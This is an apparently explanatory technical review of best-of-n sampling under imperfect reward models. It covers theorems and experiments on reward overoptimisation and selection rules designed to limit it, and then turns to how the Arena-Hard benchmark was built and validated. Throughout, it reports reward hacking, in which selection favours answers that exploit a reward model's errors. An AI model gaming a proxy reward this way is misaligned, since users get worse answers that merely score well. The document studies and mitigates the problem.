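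Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger K no longer raises the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow as log(pM). For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons M.

The theory does not give a usable value of n. Nobody has measured p for real prompts. Aouad and colleagues construct a method to show that gains of this order are achievable, but its guarantee has p√(2M) where the ceiling has 1 + 2pM. With M = 300,000 and an illustrative p of 1%, the ceiling stops rising near n = 16,000, but the guaranteed gain stops growing near n = 20.

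The bound also doesn't prove that quality ever falls, because the proxy in its construction is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. With that proxy, more selection never lowers expected quality, but the gain levels off. Expected quality can fall only if the reward model makes worse use of its data, as trained reward models presumably do.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on user prompts from Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. About a third of the training prompts concerned coding and 8% mathematics. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 600 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and formed 300 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons for training proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n on separate test prompts and recorded the highest average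 gold reward each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, this peak gain was nearly linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). Linear fits in √M and M had R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. Under the √(log M) fit, each tenfold increase in data adds less to the gain than the one before. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.42, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34.

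The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990) as one in √(log M), and a statistical test couldn't separate them. With exact labels, the tests did favour √(log M) for the larger proxies. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels lowered the R² for best-of-n to about 0.95 for the smallest proxy and 0.96 for the middle one. The theory also assumes that the gold scores for individual prompts are normally distributed, which they weren't.

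The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied prompts. They also used the test answers' gold scores to find each peak. A developer without a gold reward would have to guess n and would usually do somewhat worse.

### Must enough sampling end in reward hacking?

Liu and colleagues say only that drawing more answers may make it easier to find ones that exploit the reward model's errors. Khalaf and colleagues go further. They title their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" and cite a proof by Audrey Huang and colleagues, based on regret bounds, that best-of-n suffers reward hacking when n is large. The argument that enough sampling must lead to reward hacking needs four premises, and each is open to an objection.

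1. Every reward model overrates some answers. This is hard to deny for open requests, but an error matters only if it changes which answer comes first. Overrating a bad answer that still scores below the good ones does no harm.
2. With enough draws, the base policy will produce the overrated answers. Ordinary sampling gives almost any text some probability, so this is true in the limit, but the limit may be absurdly far away. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. To draw the best one they found from their Llama chat model would take more than 10⁵⁸⁰ attempts on average, and its score was only 1.9 points above that model's average.
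3. Overrated answers eventually outscore the good ones. This depends on whose scores extend farther at the top. Good answers also get very high scores, and a larger n finds more of those too.
4. When an overrated answer wins, the user gets something worse than a smaller n would have given. With normal, independent error, the winner is overrated at every n and yet keeps getting better.

The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues is weaker than its title suggests. Under its assumptions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout.

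The main question is whether good or bad answers dominate the highest scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this for problems where every answer is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds on these problems when the highest-scoring answer is right. At small n, this depends on whether right answers usually outscore wrong ones, but at large n it depends only on the very highest scores that right and wrong answers can reach.

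If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger standard deviation wins in the end, whatever the averages. Let right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the √(2 log n) approximation for the highest of n scores implies that the two maxima meet at about

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

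Suppose that right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the highest-scoring wrong answer is expected to overtake the highest-scoring right one at n ≈ 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, this happens at n ≈ 7. The formula is crude for such a small n, but a modest difference in spread can determine whether a developer ever encounters the problem. If right answers vary more, or if both groups vary equally and right answers have the higher mean, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

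Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This combination leads accuracy to rise and then fall as n grows. Accuracy fell at large n in some settings, particularly often with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, and kept improving or levelled off in others.

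A large n therefore doesn't have to lead to reward hacking, even though the conditions for it are common. Yano and colleagues tested only problems with a checkable answer, so it is still unknown whether the same holds for essays or advice.

### What a gold reward model cannot show about people

Where no answer key exists, the experiments above measure quality with another model, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Selection can exploit the gap between the proxy and the labels, which their experiment measures. It can also exploit the gap between the labels and what people want, for instance when labellers choose answers that only look right. An experiment that treats the gold reward as the truth cannot detect this second gap.

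A gold reward model is also more consistent than people. Aouad and colleagues tried to account for this by adding random noise to the labels, but a shared preference for confident answers, for example, would bias many labels in the same direction, and a reward model can learn that bias.

Errors shared by the proxy and the gold reward model are harder to deal with. In the founding experiment, Gao and colleagues built the proxies and the gold reward model on GPT-3 models, and they warn that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to real settings. If both models overrate the same answers, the gold curve can keep rising past the point where people would prefer answers from a smaller n. A gold curve that peaks at n = 147 is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences would peak there.

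Gao and colleagues show the answers selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n grows. With ten candidates, the system returned "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold reward was 0.48. With 100, it returned a sentence about tornadoes, and the gold reward fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it returned a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, and the gold reward was 0.55, higher than for "A sponge".

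## Selection rules that try to limit reward hacking

Best-of-n answered the riddle correctly with ten candidates and wrongly with a hundred, so the simplest protection is to cap n. A cap limits how far selection can multiply any answer's probability, but it also limits how many answers the system examines. Most of the alternative rules let the system examine many candidates while keeping the multiplier low.

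### Tuning the strength of selection

HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the cap from a set of answers that have both a reward score and a true-quality score. Let u be an answer's rank by reward score, from 0 to 1, and q(u) the true quality at that rank. The selected answer's rank has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its average quality peaks where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

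In an invented example where q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, quality rises with rank up to about the 95th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The average quality of best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at 0.82 when n = 10. It drops to 0.49 at n = 100, the same as a single draw, and to 0.09 at n = 1,000.

The same procedure tunes λ in soft best-of-n, which controls how strongly selection favours high scores. The best λ is the one at which rank and true quality are uncorrelated among the returned answers. The procedure also tunes μ in Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. For a given KL divergence, the policy with the highest expected reward score weights every possible answer with score r by exp(λr), as soft best-of-n does within its pool, but nobody can sample from this policy exactly. If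 ranks are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of this policy with μ as its only setting. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself, since a large μ leads to reward hacking just as a large n does.

In the constructed test where the proxy misscored the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. However, n was not tuned for plain best-of-n, and a smaller n might have achieved much of the same gain with less computation. In the experiments with trained proxies, some proxies disagreed with the gold reward throughout, and for these the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

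Soft best-of-n takes as much compute as best-of-n with the same pool, and Best-of-Poisson draws μ + 1 candidates on average. The one-time calibration is harder because it needs true-quality scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, so the quality of the tuned setting depends on how accurate that scorer is.

### What a fixed average error allows

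Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close a selection rule can come to a good target policy when the reward model is imperfect. Their answer depends on the reward model's error and on coverage. The error, ε, is the square root of the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards over the base policy's answers. Coverage, C, is how many times more likely the target policy's answers are, on average, under the target policy than under the base policy. If the base policy is right once in 16 draws and the target policy keeps only the right answers, each right answer becomes 16 times more likely, so C = 16. A low C is good because the base policy then already produces the target policy's answers fairly often.

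For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target's average true reward by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

As n grows, the samples are more likely to include a good answer, so C/n shrinks, but they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one, so ε√n grows.

Huang and colleagues prove that this growth can happen, by constructing problems in which the reward model's errors fall on answers the base policy rarely gives. Suppose ε = 0.05 and all the error falls on one answer in a hundred. The reward model can then overrate those answers by 0.5, because √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05. A single draw produces one of them only 1% of the time, but best-of-100 draws at least one 63% of the time and returns it if its inflated score is the highest. With the same ε, an error on one answer in 400 can be as large as 1, and best-of-400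 draws such an answer about as often.

The theorem shows that for each n, some reward model does this much damage. It can be a different model for each n, so no single reward model has to do steadily more damage as n grows. In the example with one overrated answer in a hundred, the loss levels off at 0.5 once n is large.

No selection rule can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, and best-of-n sometimes can't guarantee even that. With C = 16 and ε = 0.001, the smallest shortfall any rule can guarantee is about 0.004, while best-of-n guarantees only about 0.025, even with the ideal n of roughly 600. The only setting to adjust in best-of-n is n, and raising it to avoid missing good answers also makes it more likely that an overrated one is selected.

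### InferenceTimePessimism

The rule that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, adds a setting β. It aims to return each answer with probability

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\cdot\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

The system draws n candidates and finds the cutoff c at which the weights that multiply the base probabilities average 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. If the four room-booking answers were the whole distribution and equally likely, the cutoff would be 0.43 with β = 1. The rule would return C 47% of the time and A 17%, and it would never return D. With β = 0.1, it would always return C.

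With rewards between 0 and 1, the rule can't multiply an answer's probability by more than about 1/β, however large n is. The exponential weights in soft best-of-n allow a factor of up to e^(1/β) at the equivalent setting. For β = 0.1, the two limits are 10 and about 22,000. Huang and colleagues prove that their rule matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant and that the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. But the right β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

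In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. One test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and OASST, a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. Relative to a single draw, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the stronger reward model ArmoRM, best-of-n was slightly ahead (13.1% against 12.4%), and with Mistral-7B as the base policy it led by 64% to 53%.

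The comparison favoured the new rule because its β was tuned while n was fixed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues found that the two rules perform about equally well when n is also well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks, whose answers are simply right or wrong. The ideal target policy for such tasks raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and best-of-n with a tuned n is also close to optimal in theory for such targets.

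Finding the cutoff only requires sorting the scores, so it adds little computation after generation. In the example with C = 16, reaching the best guarantee takes about 4,000 candidates, while best-of-n needs about 600 for its weaker guarantee.

### Success measured as a win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026) reply in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that average true reward is the wrong measure. Adam Block is an author of both papers. Developers train reward models on comparisons, so it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the answers. Doubling every score also changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks.

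They measure success by the probability that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting as half. For the reward model's error they use e, the share of pairs of base-policy answers that it orders wrongly, again with an adjustment for ties. Leaving out constants, best-of-n's win rate then falls short of the target policy's by at most

$$n\,e\,\log(1/e) + E_M, \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/e)}$$

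E_M is the part of the target policy that selection cannot reproduce when it can multiply an answer's probability by at most M. For example, if the target policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time, selection with M = 16 can return that answer at most 16% of the time, so E₁₆ = 0.84. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no rule can do better than the lowest value of Me + E_M. Best-of-n with a tuned n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

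The two results are compatible because they concern different measures, average reward and win rate. Huang and colleagues' argument against best-of-n relies on rare answers with a very high true reward. Missing those answers can lower average reward a lot but barely lowers win rate. Moving from a typical answer in the top 1% to a typical one in the top 0.1% raises the chance of beating a fresh draw only from 99.5% to 99.95%. Both results imply that a large n is dangerous, since the term with e grows with n.

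Neither measure suits every use. Win rate matches how hard-prompt benchmarks report results, but it counts an answer that breaks the user's code as the same loss as a slightly dull one. The new guarantee is also weak for realistic reward models. The bound passes 100% at n ≈ 22 if the reward model misorders 1% of pairs, and is uninformative for larger n. If the model misorders 30%, the bound is uninformative from n = 3 onwards.

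Sriraman and Block extend the result to win rates against another model, as on a benchmark with a fixed baseline model. The proof assumes that the baseline is at most L times as likely as the base policy to give any particular answer, and the error term grows in proportion to L. For long answers from two unrelated models, L could be enormous. In a footnote, Sriraman and Block criticise Huang and colleagues for a similar assumption, on the grounds that modern models write such long answers.

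To stop the decline at large n, Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule than InferenceTimePessimism. The system draws n candidates, keeps the best-scoring 1/M of them, and returns one of those at random. With n = 160 and M = 16, it picks at random from the top ten. It costs the same as best-of-n with the same pool, and M still needs tuning. The paper is purely theoretical, but the invented curve q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰ gives an idea of how the rules compare when the reward score equals the rank and each rule has its best setting:

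| Rule | Best setting | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 0.82 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 11 candidates on average | 0.81 |
| Soft best-of-n, very large pool | λ = 11 | 0.81 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, very large pool | β = 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M, very large pool | M = 7 | 0.86 |

Another curve could change the order, but the differences here are small beside the cost of a badly chosen n.

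Limiting the multiplier can also lower accuracy on hard prompts. If the only correct answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, a rule with M = 7 returns it at most 7% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. Best-of-100 with the same reward model would return it 63% of the time.

### Penalising atypical answers

The rules so far treat a rare answer with a high score as equally suspicious whatever it contains. Other methods try to measure how unusual each answer is and lower its score accordingly. In the regularised best-of-n of Yuu Jinnai and colleagues (2024), the penalty is a Wasserstein distance between texts represented as vectors. For a single candidate this amounts to its average distance from the pool, so the system returns the answer with the highest

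$$\hat r(x, y_i) - \beta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Selection rules that favor answers close to the others assume that the reward model misjudges answers far from the rest. The number of pairwise distances grows with the square of n, from 120 at n = 16 to about 131,000 at n = 512.

An older approach from 2023 scores each answer with several reward models and penalises answers on which they disagree. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that they don't eliminate it. An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make, and each member adds to the computation needed for scoring.

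Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity with a single extra network. They take the internal features T(x, y) that the reward model computes partway through reading an answer, and train a small predictor P(x, y) to reproduce them on ordinary answers from the base policy. The predictor should do badly on answers unlike those, so its error serves as the penalty:

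$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

This rule is called caution. Training the predictor requires prompts but no preference labels. Scoring a candidate takes two extra passes, which can run in parallel, through networks no larger than the reward model.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K questions and tested it on three sets of tasks. The base policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was OASST, the weak one from Huang and colleagues' tests. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

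| Task | Reward score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about three points. InferenceTimePessimism, by contrast, rarely improved on the peak of best-of-n with a tuned n. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward score and returning the most typical answer worked best. The reward model did more harm than good there, so these results are weak evidence of how well cautious selection works with a strong reward model.

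The larger versions of the predictor reproduced the features with half the error but were worse detectors. They reached only 78% to 80% at n = 512, against 81% to 82% for the small versions, because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers well.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number to follow a set marker. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th to first. Requests for advice or essays often have no required format, and the best answer may be an unusual one.

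The room-booking question shows a limit that these penalties share with a capped multiplier. All four answers are ordinary, and the reward model scores the wrong explanation above the right fix, so a rule that guards against rare answers would not demote C.

### Tests on open-ended prompts

All the published results for caution, and the main results for InferenceTimePessimism, come from tasks with checkable answers. Huang and colleagues also ran a study they call preliminary on 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. GPT-4o mini compared each selected answer with the base policy's own. They repeated the sampling five times, rather than the fifty used on the other tasks, because of the cost.

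Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson on open-ended instructions from AlpacaFarm, but they measured quality with a gold reward model and used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the base policy. None of these experiments used Arena-Hard or another benchmark of difficult user prompts. This gap is important because, in theory, the rules should differ most where answers vary in quality by degrees. Huang and colleagues expect that grading whole proofs, rather than only final answers, could show a clearer difference between their rule and best-of-n.

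### When no candidate is acceptable

When every candidate is wrong, each rule above still returns one of them, and a Bradley–Terry score, with its arbitrary zero point, gives no reliable warning. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero point by letting the labeller reject all the answers on offer. With J answers, the probability of choosing answer i is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}$$

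and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting them all. An answer with a score above zero is more likely to be chosen than rejected, so it counts as acceptable for that prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, a pair with scores 1 and 0 and a pair with scores −3 and −4 look the same, since the better answer wins 73% of the time in both. In the new model, labellers reject the first pair 21% of the time and the second 94%.

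A system can generate candidates in small batches and stop as soon as one scores above a chosen threshold. If the budget runs out first, it can decline to answer or pass the request to a person. A strict threshold guards against bad answers, while a loose one mainly saves time. In Rho and Lee's tests, plain best-of-n returned unacceptable answers more than twice as often at n = 32 as at n = 1. The strict version cut these failures by 70%, and the loose one was 22% faster on average.

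These figures come from a task about the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, where acceptability is much easier to define than for a debugging request or a legal question. The method also needs new preference data. HelpSteer2-Preference has a label for pairs in which neither answer is valid, but its developers used it only to discard those pairs. The training data must also keep the natural share of rejections. Removing half of them while leaving the other choices unchanged would raise every score by about 0.69 and let some unacceptable answers pass.

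Rejecting a whole pool of unacceptable answers is harder than rejecting one, because a single overrated candidate is enough for the system to accept a bad answer. If the reward model wrongly accepts 5% of unacceptable answers, independently of one another, then at least one passes 56% of the time among 16 unacceptable candidates and 81% of the time among 32. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of candidates to keep this error rate down, so the system also rejects more good answers.

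## How hard-prompt benchmarks are built from user conversations

Many prompts people send to chatbots, such as greetings, do little to show which model is better because almost any model can answer them. Developers who build a benchmark from real conversations therefore keep only a small share of the prompts, which they call hard, challenging or high-quality.

A "hard" prompt can be one that models often answer badly, one that meets stated criteria, such as requiring specialist knowledge, or one that separates models, so that the stronger one wins reliably. A prompt can be hard in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the stronger of two models answers an easy prompt well 99% of the time and the weaker one 97%, while on a very difficult prompt the figures are 3% and 1%. Neither prompt is much use for telling which model is better. A prompt with figures of 80% and 40% is very useful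 for this, although it is far easier than the very difficult one.

Best-of-n sampling can help only on prompts where the base policy's answers vary in quality. A prompt can separate two models without such variation if one model always answers it well and the other always answers it badly.

BenchBuilder, the pipeline that produced Arena-Hard, selects prompts by stated criteria. Its developers then tested whether the finished benchmark separated models.

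### From 200,000 prompts to 500

The raw material was 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how BenchBuilder reduced them to the first version of the benchmark, Arena-Hard v0.1:

1. Remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and prompts that aren't in English.
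2. Convert each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group nearby prompts into topics. This produced 4,000 topics.
3. Ask GPT-4-Turbo which of seven qualities each prompt has, and give one point for each.
4. Discard every prompt that scores below 6 and every topic with a mean score below 5. More than 500 topics survived.
5. Choose 250 of these topics at random and draw two prompts from each.

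The developers made sure the final set contained no personal information or offensive content. They estimate the scoring cost about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and would cost about $45 with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

The topic means in step 4 must include the low-scoring prompts, because the mean of the remaining prompts alone could never fall below 6. BenchBuilder can therefore discard a demanding prompt because other prompts in its topic score low. For example, one topic with a mean of 3.2 contains "Who was the president of the US in 1975", and a question in that topic that needed real historical research would be discarded too. LMSYS's announcement of the benchmark, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), gives a stricter cut-off for topics, a mean of at least 6.

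Step 5 gives every chosen topic the same weight. If a thousand users ask about spreadsheets and ten ask about game physics, each topic still contributes two prompts. This keeps common requests from making up most of the benchmark, but a win rate on it therefore doesn't estimate how often a system would win on the requests users actually send.

### Scoring two prompts

GPT-4-Turbo is instructed to judge how well a prompt can assess the capabilities of advanced AI assistants, and to give an explanation before each yes or no. The table applies the seven criteria to two invented prompts: "Write a PostgreSQL query that lists each pair of overlapping bookings for the same room and the number of minutes they overlap" and "Tell me a joke my grandmother hasn't heard." The third column gives the share of 75,000 arena prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged to have each quality.

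| Quality | What it requires | Share of arena prompts | Database query | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A well-defined output with no ambiguity | 57.3% | Yes | No |
| Domain knowledge | Mastery of a particular field | 63.4% | Yes | No |
| Complexity | Several components or levels of depth | 35.0% | Yes | No |
| Problem-solving | Working out a solution, not just reciting facts | 34.9% | Yes | No |
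| Creativity | A creative approach or solution | 26.1% | No | Yes |
| Technical accuracy | A high degree of correctness and precision | 39.0% | Yes | No |
| Real-world application | Some practical use | 87.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | | 6 | 2 |

The database query passes, although a competent programmer could write it in minutes, while the joke that a professional comedian might struggle to write fails by a wide margin. A published example also shows that a fairly easy prompt can score highly. The annotator found six of the seven qualities in a school exercise that gives an aeroplane's mass, initial speed and acceleration, and asks for its speed after 600 metres and the force on it.

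The cut-off also determines which kinds of prompt qualify. In the sample of 75,000, 17.9% of prompts scored at least 6, but only 0.2% scored 7, so nearly every prompt that passes lacks exactly one quality. A technical request can lack creativity and still score 6, but a request for a story usually needs neither technical accuracy nor specialist knowledge, which limits its score to 5.

The developers tested whether a prompt's score predicts how well it separates models. They sampled 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 and compared pairs of models known to differ in strength. As the score rose, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B more often, and the results were similar for Claude 3 Sonnet against Haiku and for Mistral Large against Mixtral. This supports using the criteria as a rough guide to which prompts separate models. However, the experiment only shows separation as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and people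 might see the gaps differently.

### How to measure a benchmark

A model's benchmark score depends partly on which prompts the developers drew. They estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping: they randomly draw a new set of comparisons from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recompute every model's score. They do this 100 times, and the range of the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval.

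Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. On a 2024 Arena-Hard leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus had an interval of 57.9 to 62.9, Gemma 2 27B had 55.4 to 59.9, and an older version of GPT-4 had 35.1 to 40.3. The first two intervals overlap, but neither overlaps the third, so separability for these three models is two pairs out of three, or 67%.

Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is a strict test. If each interval extends 2.5 points either side of the score, the models must be 5 points apart to count as separate. An ordinary test of the difference between two independent scores would require a gap of about 3.5 points. Small gains from selection can easily fall short of either threshold. For example, if best-of-64 scores 2 points above best-of-16 with the same base policy, the benchmark doesn't separate them.

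A benchmark can have high separability and still rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would give consistent verdicts and separate models very well if their answers differed in length. The developers therefore use a second metric, called agreement with confidence, which compares the benchmark with a reference ranking based on the arena's human votes. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate them. The agreement is the average over all pairs.

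If the arena separates all three pairs above in the same order as the benchmark, the scores are 0, 1 and 1, and the agreement is 67%. If the arena instead places the older GPT-4 clearly above Gemma, the scores are 0, 1 and −1, and the agreement is 0%.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* says that it averages agreement over all pairs of models and scores a pair 0 if either ranking can't separate the two. Under that rule, agreement could not exceed 85.8%, the share of pairs the arena separated, but the paper's headline figure is 90.9%. Arena's announcement counts only the pairs that the reference ranking separates, which is consistent with the figures.

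The pair-rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. From the bootstrap, it takes the probability P̂ that the first model of a pair is worse than the second, and compares it with the outcome O, which is 1 if the reference ranks the first model lower and 0 otherwise. The score is the average squared error over N pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(\hat P - O\big)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A benchmark that gives the right order of a pair a probability of 60% has an error of 0.16 on that pair, and one that gives it 90% has an error of 0.01. If they give those probabilities to the wrong order, the errors are 0.36 and 0.81, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. A benchmark that gave every pair 50% would score 0.25.

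### The 2024 validation

The developers validated Arena-Hard v0.1 on 20 models, ranging from GPT-4-Turbo down to Vicuna 33B, that appeared on both the arena and the AlpacaEval leaderboard on 13 April 2024. These models are long outdated, so the results are best read as evidence about the method.

Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, or 166 out of 190. AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, separated 83.2%, and MT-Bench, an older set of 80 two-turn questions, separated 22.6%. The claim that Arena-Hard separates models three times better comes from the comparison with MT-Bench, but the two benchmarks differ in more than the choice of prompts. MT-Bench has far fewer questions, and its judge usually grades each answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing it with a baseline model's answer.

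MT-Bench's results also show why the developers wanted new measures. Its Spearman correlation with the arena, which compares only the order of the models, was 89.9%, but its agreement with confidence was 26.6%. It usually put the models in about the right order, but its scores couldn't separate closely ranked models with confidence. Because its forecasts were cautious, its Brier score of 0.09 was slightly better than AlpacaEval's 0.11, though worse than Arena-Hard's 0.069.

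Comparing Arena-Hard with the same number of random prompts is a fairer test of the prompt selection. The developers did this with two sets of 500 arena prompts. They also applied BenchBuilder to 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and drew two prompts from each of the 125 highest-scoring topics. They compared the resulting 250-prompt benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto, with 250 random WildChat prompts.

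| Prompt set | Separability | Agreement with the arena | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Random arena prompts, first set | 74.7% | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Random arena prompts, second set | 76.3% | 66.1% | 72.5% |
| Wild-Hard-Auto | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| Random WildChat prompts | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |

In the comparison with random arena prompts, the judge saw each pair of answers in only one order, which may be why Arena-Hard's separability and agreement are lower here than in the main validation.

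Random arena prompts already separate about three quarters of the model pairs, so choosing hard prompts accounts for only a small part of the lead over MT-Bench. It matters much more for ranking the models correctly. If the arena ranking was the same as in the main validation, the first random set's agreement with it is too low for ties alone to explain, so the set must have confidently misordered at least ten pairs of models. On ordinary prompts, the LLM judge apparently favors some models consistently when voters don't, possibly because most answers to an easy prompt are acceptable and the judge decides on style.

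### Where the 98.6% comes from

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* reports a "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings" in its abstract. The figure depends on which human votes are used as the reference and on whether style control is applied. Style control is a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of answer length and formatting. Every row below is for the same benchmark prompts.

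| Arena votes used as the reference | Style control | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | None | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| English hard prompts | None | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| English hard prompts | Arena only | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| English hard prompts | Arena and benchmark | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The correlation is 98.6% only in the last row, where the reference is limited to hard prompts and both rankings are adjusted for style. The second row has the same agreement as the last without any adjustment. Agreement is about eight points lower when the reference is all English votes, which most closely reflects what arena visitors as a whole prefer.

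The hard-prompt votes used as a reference come from a separate category of the arena's leaderboard. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) defines this category by criteria such as domain knowledge and complexity. Both are among BenchBuilder's seven qualities, so the benchmark and the category favour similar prompts.

High correlations are also easier to obtain when the models differ widely. In *JudgeArena*, a paper on a software library for running these benchmarks, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human votes on 20 newer models that are closer in strength, using 100 random English arena prompts. With Arena-Hard's judging instructions and Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge, the Spearman correlation was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.93). The experiment used neither Arena-Hard's prompts nor its original judge, so it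 doesn't refute the 2024 result, but it does show that 98.6% isn't a safe figure to assume for today's models.

### Arena-Hard v2.0

The second version, v2.0, has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and uses a different baseline model for each group. Answers to the hard prompts are compared with those of o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, and the creative writing is compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The baseline in v0.1 was a March 2023 version of GPT-4. A 50% win rate therefore means matching a different model in each case, so a system's scores on the two versions, or on the two parts of v2.0, aren't directly comparable.

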